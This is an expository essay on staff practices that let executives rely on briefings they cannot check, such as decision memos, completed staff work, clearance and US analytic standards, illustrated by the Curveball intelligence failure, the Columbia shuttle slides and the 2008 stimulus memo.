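# Staff practices that let executives rely on briefings they cannot check, and their use with AI advisers

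## Why executives depend on briefings they cannot check

Presidents, ministers, commanders and company heads base most of their decisions on briefings, which are written or spoken accounts prepared by other people. These executives seldom examine the evidence themselves. Organisations know this is risky and have developed staff practices meant to reduce the risk, such as fixing the format of memos, writing standards for analysis, assigning people to argue the other side, questioning briefers in advance and protecting channels for dissent. How well these practices work is partly an empirical question, and it has become more pressing now that AI systems also prepare briefings.

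The preparations for the Iraq war are a well-documented example of this difficulty. In early 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, had about a week to decide which intelligence claims to present to the United Nations Security Council. He and his staff went through the draft speech item by item at CIA headquarters, as Prados recounts in *The Record on Curveball* (2007), a collection of declassified documents. They kept the claim that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Almost all the evidence for it came from one Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Powell gave the speech on 5 February. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

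Powell lacked the time, the access and, on some points, the expertise to check the evidence. Even the days he spent on it were too few, and a president might give a whole morning's intelligence only half an hour. The German intelligence service held Curveball and refused to let even the CIA question him, so the CIA worked from another agency's translations of German texts. Most US agencies believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. Two days before the speech, analysts in Powell's own department sent him a memo, quoted in The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018), that disputed the claim that the tubes were made far more precisely than American rockets require. They pointed to a US rocket with the same grade of aluminium and similar tolerances. To weigh that evidence against the majority view, Powell would have needed to know something about rocket casings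 and centrifuges.

### The path of a briefing

The US intelligence agencies' public guide, *How the IC Works*, divides their work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. A simpler path is enough for discussing staff practices, in which information passes from a source to an analyst, then to a reviewer and finally to an executive. In a company, for example, a sales office supplies figures, a finance team builds the case for an acquisition, the finance director reviews it and the chief executive signs.

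German officers debriefed Curveball and passed their reports to the human-intelligence service of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated them to analysts at the CIA and elsewhere. The DIA's collectors told the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, that they were only a "conduit" and that judging the source was the analysts' job, according to the commission's 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq. Analysts could judge whether the story was consistent and technically possible, but they could not establish from their desks whether the man had been where he said he was.

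In its final stages, a briefing can pass through many people in a short time. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013) describes how the CIA produced the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence document for the president and a few senior officials, in about 1995. Staff met early on the day before delivery, heard what the previous edition's readers had asked about, and spent the day gathering items. By 8 p.m. a draft was ready for the CIA's head of analysis and its director. Editing went on all night, and between about 6 and 9 a.m. briefers took the document to its readers and stayed to answer questions. Items are typically one page long because readers are too busy for a lengthy memo, according to The Cipher Brief's *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*. The staff who prepare the Brief can also change agencies, as they did in 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of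 National Intelligence, transferred them from the CIA to her own organisation, according to PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*.

Executives do challenge the briefers who report to them. Under George H.W. Bush, the national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and his deputy Robert Gates met the briefers before the president did and demanded to know what evidence they had. Gates called it "a real grilling". But briefers can answer only from what has reached them. Scowcroft's account, which Treverton also quotes, points to another weakness. He said decision-makers take facts "pretty much wholesale", trust interpretation a little less, and often treat predictions as one opinion among others. Curveball's claims about the trucks were passed up as facts, which decision-makers question least.

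Each staff practice applies somewhere on this path. Analytic standards and structured techniques guide the analyst's work. Red cells (separate teams that produce alternative views) and murder boards (panels that question a briefer harshly) are used before the executive hears the case, and a decision memo sets the form in which she receives it. A dissent channel lets staff raise an objection without going through the reviewers. Stated probabilities stay with a judgment until it reaches the executive and can be scored afterwards.

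### Five ways a briefing can fail

Analysts can reason well and still reach a false conclusion if their source is wrong. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from an informant code-named Curveball. He claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records later showed that he was not in Iraq at the time.

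The analysis can be wrong even when the facts are sound. The WMD Commission found that analysts studying the aluminium tubes had concentrated on whether the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. They set aside the fact that the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts took this for a cover story, and by then almost no observation could have counted against the centrifuge theory.

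A briefing can leave out something the executive needs to know. A CIA division chief said that a German official had warned him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. One of his officers argued against relying on Curveball at a heated meeting that December, and the official who wrote up the meeting played down her doubts. The Commission noticed that criticism of Curveball grew milder when people put it in writing and as it rose through the chain of command. It found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed the doubts to Powell. The CIA's deputy director, McLaughlin, later said that he had not known the material was likely fabricated and would never have allowed the use of such material. Another omission was purely clerical. The DIA declared a different source a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and his information went into both the agencies'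 joint estimate of October 2002 and Powell's speech.

An account can also be slanted, which differs from omission in that the selection and wording favour one conclusion. Iraq is a weaker example than many people assume, because the Commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments. It did find that headlines in the President's Daily Brief were more alarmist than the text beneath them. McLaughlin also recalled that much of the work on the speech was removing unreliable material, a good deal of which "the policy community" had added. Slant can also arise without anyone ordering it. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and the withdrawal of security clearances are teaching US intelligence staff that only silence protects their jobs. Staff who have learned this can produce a lopsided briefing without writing anything false.

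Finally, the executive can misread a briefing that its writers thought clear. The October 2002 estimate called Curveball a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible", apparently meaning that his reports were technically plausible. A lay reader would think he was reliable. The WMD Commission raised a similar worry about the phrase "most agencies believe", which may conceal that the dissenting agency knows the subject best.

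The distinctions matter because a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. Hard questioning of an analyst will not expose a liar whom the analyst believes. Precise wording prevents misreading, but it does not correct an error in the briefing and may make it more persuasive.

### What a non-expert can go on

An executive who cannot check a claim can try to judge the people making it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how novices could be justified in trusting one expert over a rival without becoming experts themselves, and listed five kinds of evidence they could use.

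The novice can first consider the experts' own arguments, though she will be unable to tell whether many of their premises are true. Goldman calls such premises esoteric. She can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some sign that the first knows more, although a well-coached speaker can fake the fluency.

Goldman also gives a formal account of how much agreement from other experts should count. Let H be the claim, X a first expert's believing it, and Y a second expert's believing it. Learning that the first expert believes the claim should multiply the listener's odds that it is true by P(X | H) / P(X | not-H), which is how many times likelier that expert is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. Learning that the second expert agrees should multiply those odds again, by P(Y | X and H) /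 P(Y | X and not-H). If the second expert would follow the first just as readily whether the claim were true or false, this second ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence.

For example, suppose an expert believes 80 per cent of true claims of this kind and 20 per cent of false ones. He is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true, so his belief should raise a listener's confidence from 50 to 80 per cent. If an equally good second expert independently reaches the same view, her confidence should rise to about 94 per cent. But if the second expert echoes the first nine times in ten, whether or not the claim is true, her confidence should stay at 80 per cent, even if ten more like him agree.

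In *When experts disagree*, Coady grants that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The practical problem for an executive is that she rarely knows how independent her advisers are. Powell told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness account of the mobile plants. There were three of these sources, and each had supplied one report. The DIA had already declared one of them a fabricator, and another later recanted.

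The third kind of evidence is appraisal by third parties, including credentials. Executives have plenty of it, since every adviser comes with a rank, a career and somebody's recommendation. But this evidence is weaker than it looks when the appraisers depend on the person they are appraising. The deputy director's assistant regarded one CIA weapons analyst as the "master" of the Curveball case and looked to her for answers, and the deputy director also remembered receiving strong assurances from her.

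Interests and biases, the fourth kind, are often among the easiest things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Financial interests are simpler to identify than other kinds. The analyst who vouched for Curveball worked in a unit that had already used Curveball's reports in the October 2002 estimate, and Prados judges that the unit therefore had a stake in the source being truthful. An outsider would not easily spot that stake, and a bias that a whole profession shares is even harder to see.

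Goldman thinks the fifth kind, track records, may be the best. A novice cannot tell an expert's right answers from wrong ones when they are given, but he argues that she can check some of them later, because time turns esoteric claims into ordinary ones. Few people can calculate whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A novice can recognise the expertise of someone who is repeatedly right about such things. But novices only occasionally have the record, and an executive will not have it either unless somebody wrote the forecasts down in a form that can be scored.

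So an executive usually has shortened arguments, agreement among advisers who may or may not have reached their views independently, many credentials and a rough idea of who wants what. She seldom has their track records. In one respect she is worse off than Goldman's novice, who hears two rival experts. Reviewers tend to settle disagreements before a briefing reaches her, so she may not learn that there was a dispute unless she has arranged for advisers with opposed interests. When agencies withdraw from joint assessments, the problem is the opposite, because their views are not brought together. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay 2026) reports that in 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which assembles the agencies' common view, and has only partly resumed. As a result, decision-makers got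 fewer reports that combined the agencies' views.

Goldman called his own verdict "decidedly mixed." A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues for giving the problem up because trying to solve it will not reliably lead from doubt to a better justified judgment. An executive with a deadline cannot stop at suspending belief, as a philosopher can, because declining to act is also a decision.

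### Four levels of success, and the trouble with the highest

Claims that a practice "works" can refer to quite different results. A study may measure any of four outcome levels:

1. whether people followed the practice;
2. whether raters judged the reasoning to be better;
3. whether the judgments were more accurate;
4. whether the decisions turned out better.

Success at one level does not establish success at the next. The October 2002 estimate carried the confidence labels that good practice recommends, with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and "high confidence" that it had biological weapons. Both judgments were wrong. For the US directive on analytic standards, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, 2018) identifies the assumptions needed to infer accuracy from success at the lower levels. People must be able to apply the standards consistently,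 the standards must capture the main elements of good reasoning, and good reasoning must lead to more accurate judgments. Any of these could fail, but readers tend to accept the last too quickly. Sound reasoning from a false report can give a false answer, and a rater who sees only the text cannot tell that the report was false.

Even an accurate briefing may not improve a decision. In August 1991 the CIA warned George H.W. Bush that a coup attempt in the Soviet Union was very likely. Bush asked Gates whether to take the warning seriously, Gates said yes, and the attempt came within days. The warning was accurate, but we cannot tell from that alone what Bush did differently because of it. Conversely, an inaccurate briefing may not mislead the president. When the CIA predicted that Daniel Ortega would win Nicaragua's election, Bush bet his briefer an ice cream that the agency was wrong, and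 he won the bet.

Executives care most about how their decisions turn out, but outcomes are the hardest thing to credit to a practice. Large decisions are few and unlike one another, so people can draw the wrong lesson from one vivid case. After the 1991 Gulf War, US agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. The WMD Commission found that this humbling experience influenced their assessments for years, and by 2002 they were making the opposite mistake. Outcomes also depend on luck. If Iraq had turned out to have mobile laboratories, the same thin evidence and poor vetting would probably have passed for good intelligence work, and no commission would have looked for the flaws. Because inquiries follow disasters, there is hardly any comparable record of the briefings that went well.

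Secrecy makes briefings even harder to check. The Commission interviewed hundreds of officials and still could not settle who had told whom about Curveball. The division chief said that he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone on the night before the speech. Tenet confirmed the call but denied that Curveball came up. There is also no record of what would have happened if the doubts had reached Powell. He would very likely have cut the mobile plants from his speech, but nobody knows whether that would have changed the decision to invade.

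Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the quality of forecasts and analysis instead of the executive's decisions. They can score hundreds of forecasts once the answers are known, or give two groups of analysts the same problem and teach only one group a technique. Such studies can show a gain in accuracy or in rated reasoning, but researchers can only infer whether an executive would then have decided better.

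## Decision memos and completed staff work

A decision memo is a short paper that sets out a problem and usually recommends a course of action for the executive to approve or reject. Its form determines how much of the staff's work she sees. Some executives get a finished document that needs only a signature, while others get several options, the arguments for and against each, and a note of which offices disagree.

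### Completed staff work

The doctrine behind the finished document is called completed staff work. Its best-known statement is a one-page memorandum, *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work* (Lerch, 1942). Archer Lerch was deputy to the Provost Marshal General, the head of the US Army's military police, and the *Army and Navy Journal* published the text on 29 January 1942. Other officers issued it under their own names. Smith (1943) issued almost the same text, titled *Completed Staff Work*, to supply and transport staffs in the First Canadian Army. Lerch's earlier date suggests that he wrote it, but offices copied the text so freely that the original may be older than any signed version.

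In Lerch's procedure, the staff officer studies the problem and works out every detail. He does not ask the chief about those details, "no matter how perplexing they may be", but he should consult other staff officers. He writes and rewrites until he has a single proposed action, the best of those he has considered. He then turns it into a document for the chief to sign, such as a letter to somebody else, usually "without accompanying comment". A memorandum that explains the matter to the chief does not count as completed staff work. Before handing the document over, the officer asks himself whether he would sign it in the chief's place and stake his professional reputation on its being right. If not, he reworks it.

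The practice appeals to busy executives. Lerch wanted to spare the chief "half-baked ideas, voluminous memoranda, and immature oral presentments", and he accepted that the staff might have to work harder. His doctrine also discourages staff from passing problems upward just because they are hard. Later US Army manuals kept a similar division of labour. The sentence "Details belong to the staff" appears in a 1962 manual quoted in Meyer (2018), *Army Staff Doctrine Development toward Mission Command*.

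But the executive loses a good deal of information. She does not see which options the officer rejected or why he rejected them. He has also dealt with any objections from the offices he consulted before the paper reaches her. Nor can she tell whether the proposed action was far better than the next best or only slightly better. Lerch allowed her to ask for an explanation, but he thought a chief would usually recognise the proper result at once. That is plausible for matters she knows well, but much less so for those on which she depends most on her staff.

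She is still responsible for the result. The Army's 1940 staff manual, which Meyer also quotes, made the commander alone responsible for everything his unit did or failed to do, and did not let him shift this responsibility to his staff. The arrangement therefore depends on good staff work, and staff work is sometimes poor. Meyer cites an Army review of training exercises in 2016, in which 98 of the 302 observations that called for improvement concerned how staffs run operations and support the commander. Another report from that year found that staffs had prepared poor estimates, which limited what commanders could decide. A commander who sees only a clean document ready for signature cannot tell that the estimate behind it was poor.

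### The options memo

An options memo gives the executive some of this information back. It describes the alternatives, their costs and the objections to them, and it records which affected offices concur.

The two forms can be combined. Under *FM 6-0* (2014), a U.S. Army manual on staff work, a staff study still included a memorandum ready for the commander to sign. The staff also had to coordinate the study with all affected organisations and include a statement of nonconcurrence from anyone who disagreed. They had to consider at least two solutions, because developing only one to save time could create more problems than it avoided. The Army has since issued a new edition and moved much of the planning material to another manual, according to its *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

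The 2014 manual also had a procedure for comparing solutions. Staff first discarded any that failed basic tests, for example because they were illegal or needed more resources than were available. They measured each remaining solution against a fixed benchmark, and only then compared the solutions with each other, commonly in a table of criteria. Staff could weight the criteria, and the weights were to reflect the judgment of the decision-maker or of acknowledged experts. An executive who sets the weights before she knows how the options score keeps some control over a choice whose details she cannot check.

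Marine Corps Installations East, a US military command, limits its decision papers to one page, or two if the issue is complex. Headings such as "Opposing Views" and "Other Staff Positions" are optional, so an executive who reads a paper without an "Opposing Views" paragraph cannot tell whether everyone agreed or the drafter left out the objections.

### One decision in both forms

Suppose that the head of a regional health service has to replace ten worn-out ambulances, and that her staff officer considers three courses:

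- Buying new ambulances costs $1.5 million, plus $80,000 a year for maintenance. He expects them to last eight years.
- Leasing costs $280,000 a year, including maintenance.
- Rebuilding the old ambulances costs $600,000, plus $120,000 a year for maintenance, and keeps them going for three years.

Buying costs about $268,000 per year of service, leasing $280,000 and rebuilding $320,000, so the officer favours buying. The workshop manager objects that the previous fleet lasted only seven years. If the new one does the same, buying will cost about $294,000 a year, more than leasing.

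Under Lerch's doctrine, the executive receives a purchase order for ten ambulances with a space for her signature. An options memo is instead a page listing the three courses of action and their yearly costs, with a recommendation to buy and a note of the workshop's objection.

| What she may want to know | Purchase order | Options memo |
|---|---|---|
| What she is agreeing to | Ten ambulances for $1.5 million | The same |
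| What else the staff considered | Not shown | Leasing and rebuilding, with costs |
| How close the choice was | Not shown | About $12,500 a year between buying and leasing |
| Who disagrees, and why | Not shown | The workshop, which expects a shorter service life |
| What would change the answer | Not shown | A service life under seven and a half years |
| Whether the quoted prices are right | Not shown | Not shown |

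The memo shows her what to ask, even though she is still not an expert on ambulances. She can have someone look up when the service retired its previous vehicles, which takes a few minutes and needs no special knowledge. For a difference of $12,500 a year, she may reasonably prefer the purchase order and the time it saves. But a purchase order looks the same whether the staff's disagreement was trivial or serious.

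A staff officer can steer an executive by choosing which options to include in a memo. For example, the options might be to lease, buy or rebuild, with rebuilding clearly the most expensive. If the officer left out the lease, the executive would still have two options, but buying would look like an easy winner.

### An option that never reached the president-elect

Something similar happened in December 2008, when Barack Obama's incoming economic team wrote him a 57-page memo on the financial crisis. Scheiber (2012) obtained an earlier draft and compared it with the final text in *The Memo that Larry Summers Didn’t Want Obama to See*. Christina Romer, who was about to become the chief White House economist, had calculated that returning the economy to full employment by early 2011 would take a stimulus of about $1.8 trillion over two years. Larry Summers, Obama's top economic adviser, dismissed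 this as impractical. Romer then proposed a compromise of $1.2 trillion, alongside options of about $600 billion and $850 billion. Less than a day before the memo was due, Summers told her he was inclined to leave the $1.2 trillion option out too, and she protested but gave way.

The final memo concentrated on the two smaller figures, and so did the meeting with Obama on 16 December. Romer mentioned that she would prefer more than a trillion dollars, and Summers agreed that bigger would be better, but the group did not discuss the idea at length and settled on nearly $800 billion.

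Summers also wanted a large stimulus, but he thought Congress would never pass $1.2 trillion and that Obama's political staff would stop taking the economists seriously if they asked for it. Slate's *Why $1.8 Trillion Was Never on the Table* (2012) considers the possibility that he was right. Other members of the team worried about frightening the financial markets, and a bigger request might have led Obama's advisers to dismiss Romer and Summers as cranks and turn to cutting deficits even sooner.

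This is a reasonable defence of Summers as an advocate but a weaker defence of the memo as a briefing. Obama had political advisers to tell him what Congress would accept. He needed the economists to tell him how large the problem was, and $1.8 trillion was an answer to that question even if nobody could have enacted it. Peter Orszag, the incoming budget director, opposed even Romer's compromise of $1.2 trillion but later said it should have been in the memo. He thought the president should see anything a senior member of the team wants him to see, along with the pros and cons. Scheiber concedes that Obama was never going to propose $1.8 trillion. He suggests only that Obama might have felt more urgency had he known how far his plan fell short.

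### Clearance and the disappearance of disagreement

Before a memo goes to the executive, the drafter normally sends it to every office with a stake in the matter. Staff call this coordination, and they say that an office "clears" the text or "concurs" when it approves. Coordination helps because the people who must carry out a decision often know of obstacles the drafter missed. The 2014 Army manual made coordination a minimum requirement for any proposal, however informal. A squad leader, for instance, would check with the squad to his right that their fields of fire overlapped.

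But clearance also lets an office hold up a paper, so a drafter with a deadline will look for wording that everyone can accept. Suppose the workshop manager will not clear a memo that promises eight years of service from the new ambulances. The drafter offers "a service life in line with past experience" instead. The manager takes this to mean seven years, the finance office takes it to mean eight, and both sign. The executive then reads that all offices concur. Nobody has told her anything false, but she never learns of the one disagreement that would have shown her what to check.

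She may also give the signatures too much weight. Goldman's argument about experts implies that agreement is weak evidence for a claim if people would have agreed whether or not it was true. When offices have bargained their way to a vague sentence, their signatures show that they accept the wording, but are only weak evidence about the ambulances.

Rank can remove disagreement without any bargaining. Romer was reluctant to second-guess Summers on politics because he had so much more experience in government. Similarly, doubts about Curveball were softened as they moved up the CIA. An executive can reduce the problem by having each dissenting office state its objection in its own words and barring the drafter from editing it. Her memos will then be longer, and she will face more of the arguments that completed staff work was supposed to spare her.

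### Slides and the loss of the Columbia

Doubts can also drop out when people shorten a briefing for a more senior audience. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. While Columbia was still in orbit, a team of engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater and presented the results on slides from Boeing.

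The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced one of these slides in its August 2003 report, with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information. According to its title, test data indicated "conservatism", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that the damage estimate erred on the safe side. The word actually referred to the choice of test models. The last line of the slide gave the volume of the debris as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the tests, so the foam was about 640 times larger than anything in the data used to calibrate the model. Later analysis reduced this to 400 times. Tufte suggested that a better title would have called the models irrelevant. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings ranging from a barely detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone on board.

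The engineers had cut their first briefing to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes. The managers in charge of the mission got a three-minute version. The Board thought it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. It criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. Its own investigators kept getting slides from officials when they might have expected reports.

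NASA also carried conclusions forward without the reasoning behind them. Foam struck a booster rocket on a flight in 2002, and managers approved the next launch after little more than a restatement of earlier assessments. After foam struck Columbia, the chair of the mission management team asked to see the rationale for that approval and called it "lousy" in an email.

The slides were probably not the main cause of the failure. Managers had turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the damaged area, and the leader of the key meeting hurried towards the conclusion that the flight was safe. Three minutes would have been too short to read a good technical paper, too. But the size of the mismatch between the foam and the test data was the most important fact on the slide, and it would have been harder to obscure if the writer had had to explain it in a full paragraph.

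### Memos read in silence

In *To our shareowners* (2018), Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos explained that the company's staff write six-page memos in continuous prose instead of using slides. Everyone at the meeting reads the memo in silence before the discussion starts, which at least ensures that executives who are short of time have read the argument. Writing in full sentences also makes staff state how one claim supports another, which they can skip in bullet points.

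Bezos wrote that the quality of the memos "varies widely" and that the weak ones usually come from people who expected to finish in a day or two. A great memo may take a week or more, because the writers have to share drafts with colleagues, put the text aside for a few days and edit it again. Few executives facing an urgent decision can wait that long.

By tradition, Amazon memos never carry their authors' names, because each memo comes from the whole team. This may help readers judge the argument without regard to rank. But it removes evidence that a non-expert could use, including the writer's record and interests. Lerch's officer, by contrast, stakes his own reputation on the paper.

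Bezos drew on Amazon's experience with memos, which doesn't show how the company would have done with slides. Amazon has been extremely successful, but the same letter mentions billions of dollars' worth of failures. Bezos also found it very hard to spell out what makes a memo great, though he thought readers usually agree when they see one. Their agreement is evidence of how they rate the reasoning, but a beautifully written memo could still be wrong.

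### Do more options lead to better decisions?

The best-known evidence on developing more than one option comes from Paul Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University. In *Surprising but true* (1999), he analysed 356 decisions by managers in companies, public agencies and non-profit organisations in the United States and Canada. The managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. Those decisions succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the rest.

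One of his cases shows the danger of considering only one option. The head of an air-conditioning company accepted an outside firm's idea for a solar heat pump, and the company spent eight years trying to build a crucial part. He never looked for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. His subordinates were reluctant to tell him that the idea did not work, and he gave it up only when falling energy costs removed the reason for it.

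For each decision, Nutt separately interviewed the person responsible and a second participant, and revised his summary until they agreed on what had happened. He then asked two people other than the decision-maker whether the organisation had put the decision to use, and asked again two years later. Continued use was his main measure of success. A merger, for example, counted as a success if the companies completed it. An organisation that sensibly abandoned a bad plan would therefore have counted as a failure. However, Nutt reports that decisions in use also tended to score higher on his indicators of value, which makes the measure less arbitrary than it sounds.

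The larger difficulty is that the managers chose how many options to develop. Those with more time, more money or less political pressure may have searched more widely and also found it easier to carry out whatever they chose. The decisions may also have differed in complexity. *How decision makers evaluate alternatives and the influence of complexity* (Nutt, 1998) used the number of alternatives as one measure of it. The sample was not random either, since a top executive in each organisation suggested the decision to study. Even in a random sample, the gap of 14 percentage points would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 12 points, because at most 71 of the 356 decisions involved several options.

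Another of Nutt's comparisons comes closer to completed staff work. In almost 40 per cent of cases, managers had an expert find a solution and withheld approval until the expert had made the case for it. Organisations fully adopted 47 per cent of these decisions, compared with 73 per cent when managers involved a task force of affected people. Nutt explains that the experts concentrated on building arguments and neglected to win over the people whose cooperation they needed. This is a good reason to consult widely, but it does not show that the experts had picked the wrong solutions.

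Memex's *How to make better decisions*, a blog post, cites a more striking figure from a study at one technology firm. Leaders there looked back at decisions from ten years earlier, and the share they judged to have turned out very well was six times higher when they had considered two alternatives instead of one. This result deserves much less weight than Nutt's because it comes from a single company whose leaders were judging their own decisions in hindsight.

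Nutt's interviews and the accounts from NASA, Amazon and the Obama transition do not compare similar executives who received different kinds of memo. A direct test would give two groups of executives the same decision and facts in different memo formats, hide a serious flaw in the recommended option, and count how many people in each group found it. Experiments on devil's advocates come fairly close, because they use an unchallenged staff recommendation as the comparison. Without such a test, the case for showing executives the alternatives rests mainly on the argument that they cannot question a choice they do not know the staff has made.

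## Written standards for intelligence analysis

Analytic standards are written rules for how an intelligence assessment must present its sources, assumptions, uncertainty and alternatives. The best-known set is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which applies to all US intelligence agencies.

The directive grew out of two failures. The agencies had not foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their estimate of October 2002 was wrong about Iraq's weapons. In December 2004 Congress passed a reform act that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies. The act's rules on analysis, now in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity*, require regular reviews of finished intelligence by someone who took no part in producing it. Reviewers should check how a product describes its sources, expresses uncertainty,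 separates intelligence from the analysts' own views and treats alternatives. According to Bishop's *Benchmarking Best Practices* (2024), ODNI expanded these four points to eight in the directive it issued in 2007 and to nine in the 2015 revision.

Amendments in 2022 and 2023 strengthened the position of the ombuds, an official who handles complaints about biased analysis, and made training annual. The text does not seem to have changed in 2026. In July, the Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gave the date of the 2015 version. But the list also omits the 2022 and 2023 amendments, so it could miss another small one. According to a notice on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page, the agencies' policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

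### What analysts must show the reader

ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets five standards for intelligence analysis. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine rules of "tradecraft". To be objective, analysts must consider contrary information and use methods that reveal their own biases. To be independent, they must not shape an assessment to suit an audience or a policy. They must also know their readers' schedules, point out gaps in the evidence, and work with collectors to fill those gaps.

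An executive will notice if a briefing arrives too late, but she can hardly judge from the text whether its writer was objective or had looked at everything available. The nine tradecraft standards are more useful to her because they require analysts to include things in the text that she can look for. Staff know these standards by one-word names: sourcing, uncertainty, distinguishing, alternatives, relevance, logic, consistency, accuracy and visual.

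Several of these standards mainly make a product clearer or more useful. Analysts should put the main message first, support it with coherent reasoning, explain what it means for the reader, and use charts or maps where they work better than words. They must also say how likely an event is, using a fixed scale of probability terms. With that judgment, they must say how sound its basis is. Under the accuracy standard, they should not avoid a difficult judgment for fear of being wrong.

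The sourcing standard deals with evidence the executive cannot inspect. Analysts follow a companion rule, Directive 206, when they write "source descriptors". These include details such as how the source got the information, how old the information is, what the source's motives may be and whether anyone has validated the source. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which gives the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole and identifies the most important sources. A separate standard from December 2024 covers how to cite public and commercially available information.

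A descriptor and a summary statement together would have shown Powell how much depended on Curveball, whom the CIA had not questioned. But analysts can describe only what they know about a source, so the sourcing rules work only if somebody has checked the source and told the analysts the result.

Analysts must also distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition used to frame or support an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, analysts should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. An executive who knows nothing about missile fuel may still be able to judge some of these assumptions better than the analyst can, such as an assumption that a foreign president she has negotiated with for years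 will not risk an election defeat.

The standard on alternatives requires analysts to both identify and assess other plausible explanations, especially when the evidence is uncertain or an unlikely event would have serious effects. The analysts who studied Iraq's aluminium tubes knew the tubes might be meant for rockets but did not assess that explanation fairly.

A product should also state whether its main judgments agree with earlier ones and, if they do not, what new information or reasoning led to the change. This explains the present judgment and gives the executive a small part of the track record that Goldman thought novices usually lack. Analysts should also point out significant disagreements between agencies.

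Indicators are observations that would change a judgment. The directive has no separate standard for them but calls for them in its rules on uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives. They let an executive check a judgment later. She cannot assess the evidence for a coming coup today, but she can find out next week whether the army has cancelled leave. Naming indicators also makes analysts consider what would change their minds. Believers in the centrifuge theory might have noticed their own rigidity if they had been required to do this.

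### A weak paragraph, rewritten

Suppose that an analyst writes this about an invented country:

> Multiple sources confirm that Norland is preparing to close the Kell Strait to foreign ships. The navy has moved mines to its northern base, and the government is determined to retaliate for the new sanctions. A closure could come at any time and would drive up oil prices.

A version that follows the standards might read:

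> Norland is likely to close the Kell Strait to foreign ships by the end of August, which would drive up oil prices. Our confidence in this judgment is low because only one person, a port official, has told us that the navy plans a closure. His reports on ship movements have been accurate for three years, but he heard of this plan from a relative and we have not confirmed it. A newspaper story about the plan probably came from him too. In March we thought a closure unlikely. We changed our view because of his report and because satellite images from 2 May show about 40 mines at the navy's northern base, which had none in March. The mines could instead be for the navy's exercise in June. We will lower our estimate if they go back into storage after the exercise and raise it if minelaying ships leave port before it. We are also assuming that the government would give up its own income from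 the strait to retaliate for the new sanctions. If it would not, a closure is unlikely.

The "multiple sources" are some photographs, one official and a newspaper that was probably repeating him. The first version stated the government's determination to retaliate as a fact, but it is an assumption. The executive still cannot interpret a satellite image, but she can ask her finance ministry how badly Norland needs the income from the strait and have someone watch for the minelayers.

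The new version is almost four times as long, which is a real drawback when an item in the President's Daily Brief typically has to fit on one page. ODNI sensibly lets analysts adapt the standards to a product's purpose and deadline, but this also gives a hurried writer a reason to leave out the June exercise. The new version is still misleading if the official's relative made up the plan.

### Ratings, training and the ombuds

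ODNI reviews products from across the agencies, and each agency must run its own reviews and report on them every year. The evaluators use a 26-page rating scale that ODNI has not published. Some of what is known about the scale comes from van Gelder, a member of the SWARM Project, a University of Melbourne research group that has studied it. For most of the standards, raters score a product as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) and add written comments. Two raters agree on an evaluation, a third checks it, and the results go into a database.

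These evaluations come after publication, too late to help an executive who has already acted on the product. The findings go to Congress and the agencies, and ODNI uses good examples in training. An executive could reasonably ask how the office that briefs her usually scores, though past scores would measure how well the office follows the standards, not how often it is right.

Editors can apply the standards earlier. Bishop describes an experiment at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps. Editors there labelled each change to a text with the standard it served. The team thought analysts might accept such edits more readily and follow the standards more closely. Bishop presents this as a promising practice but gives no results.

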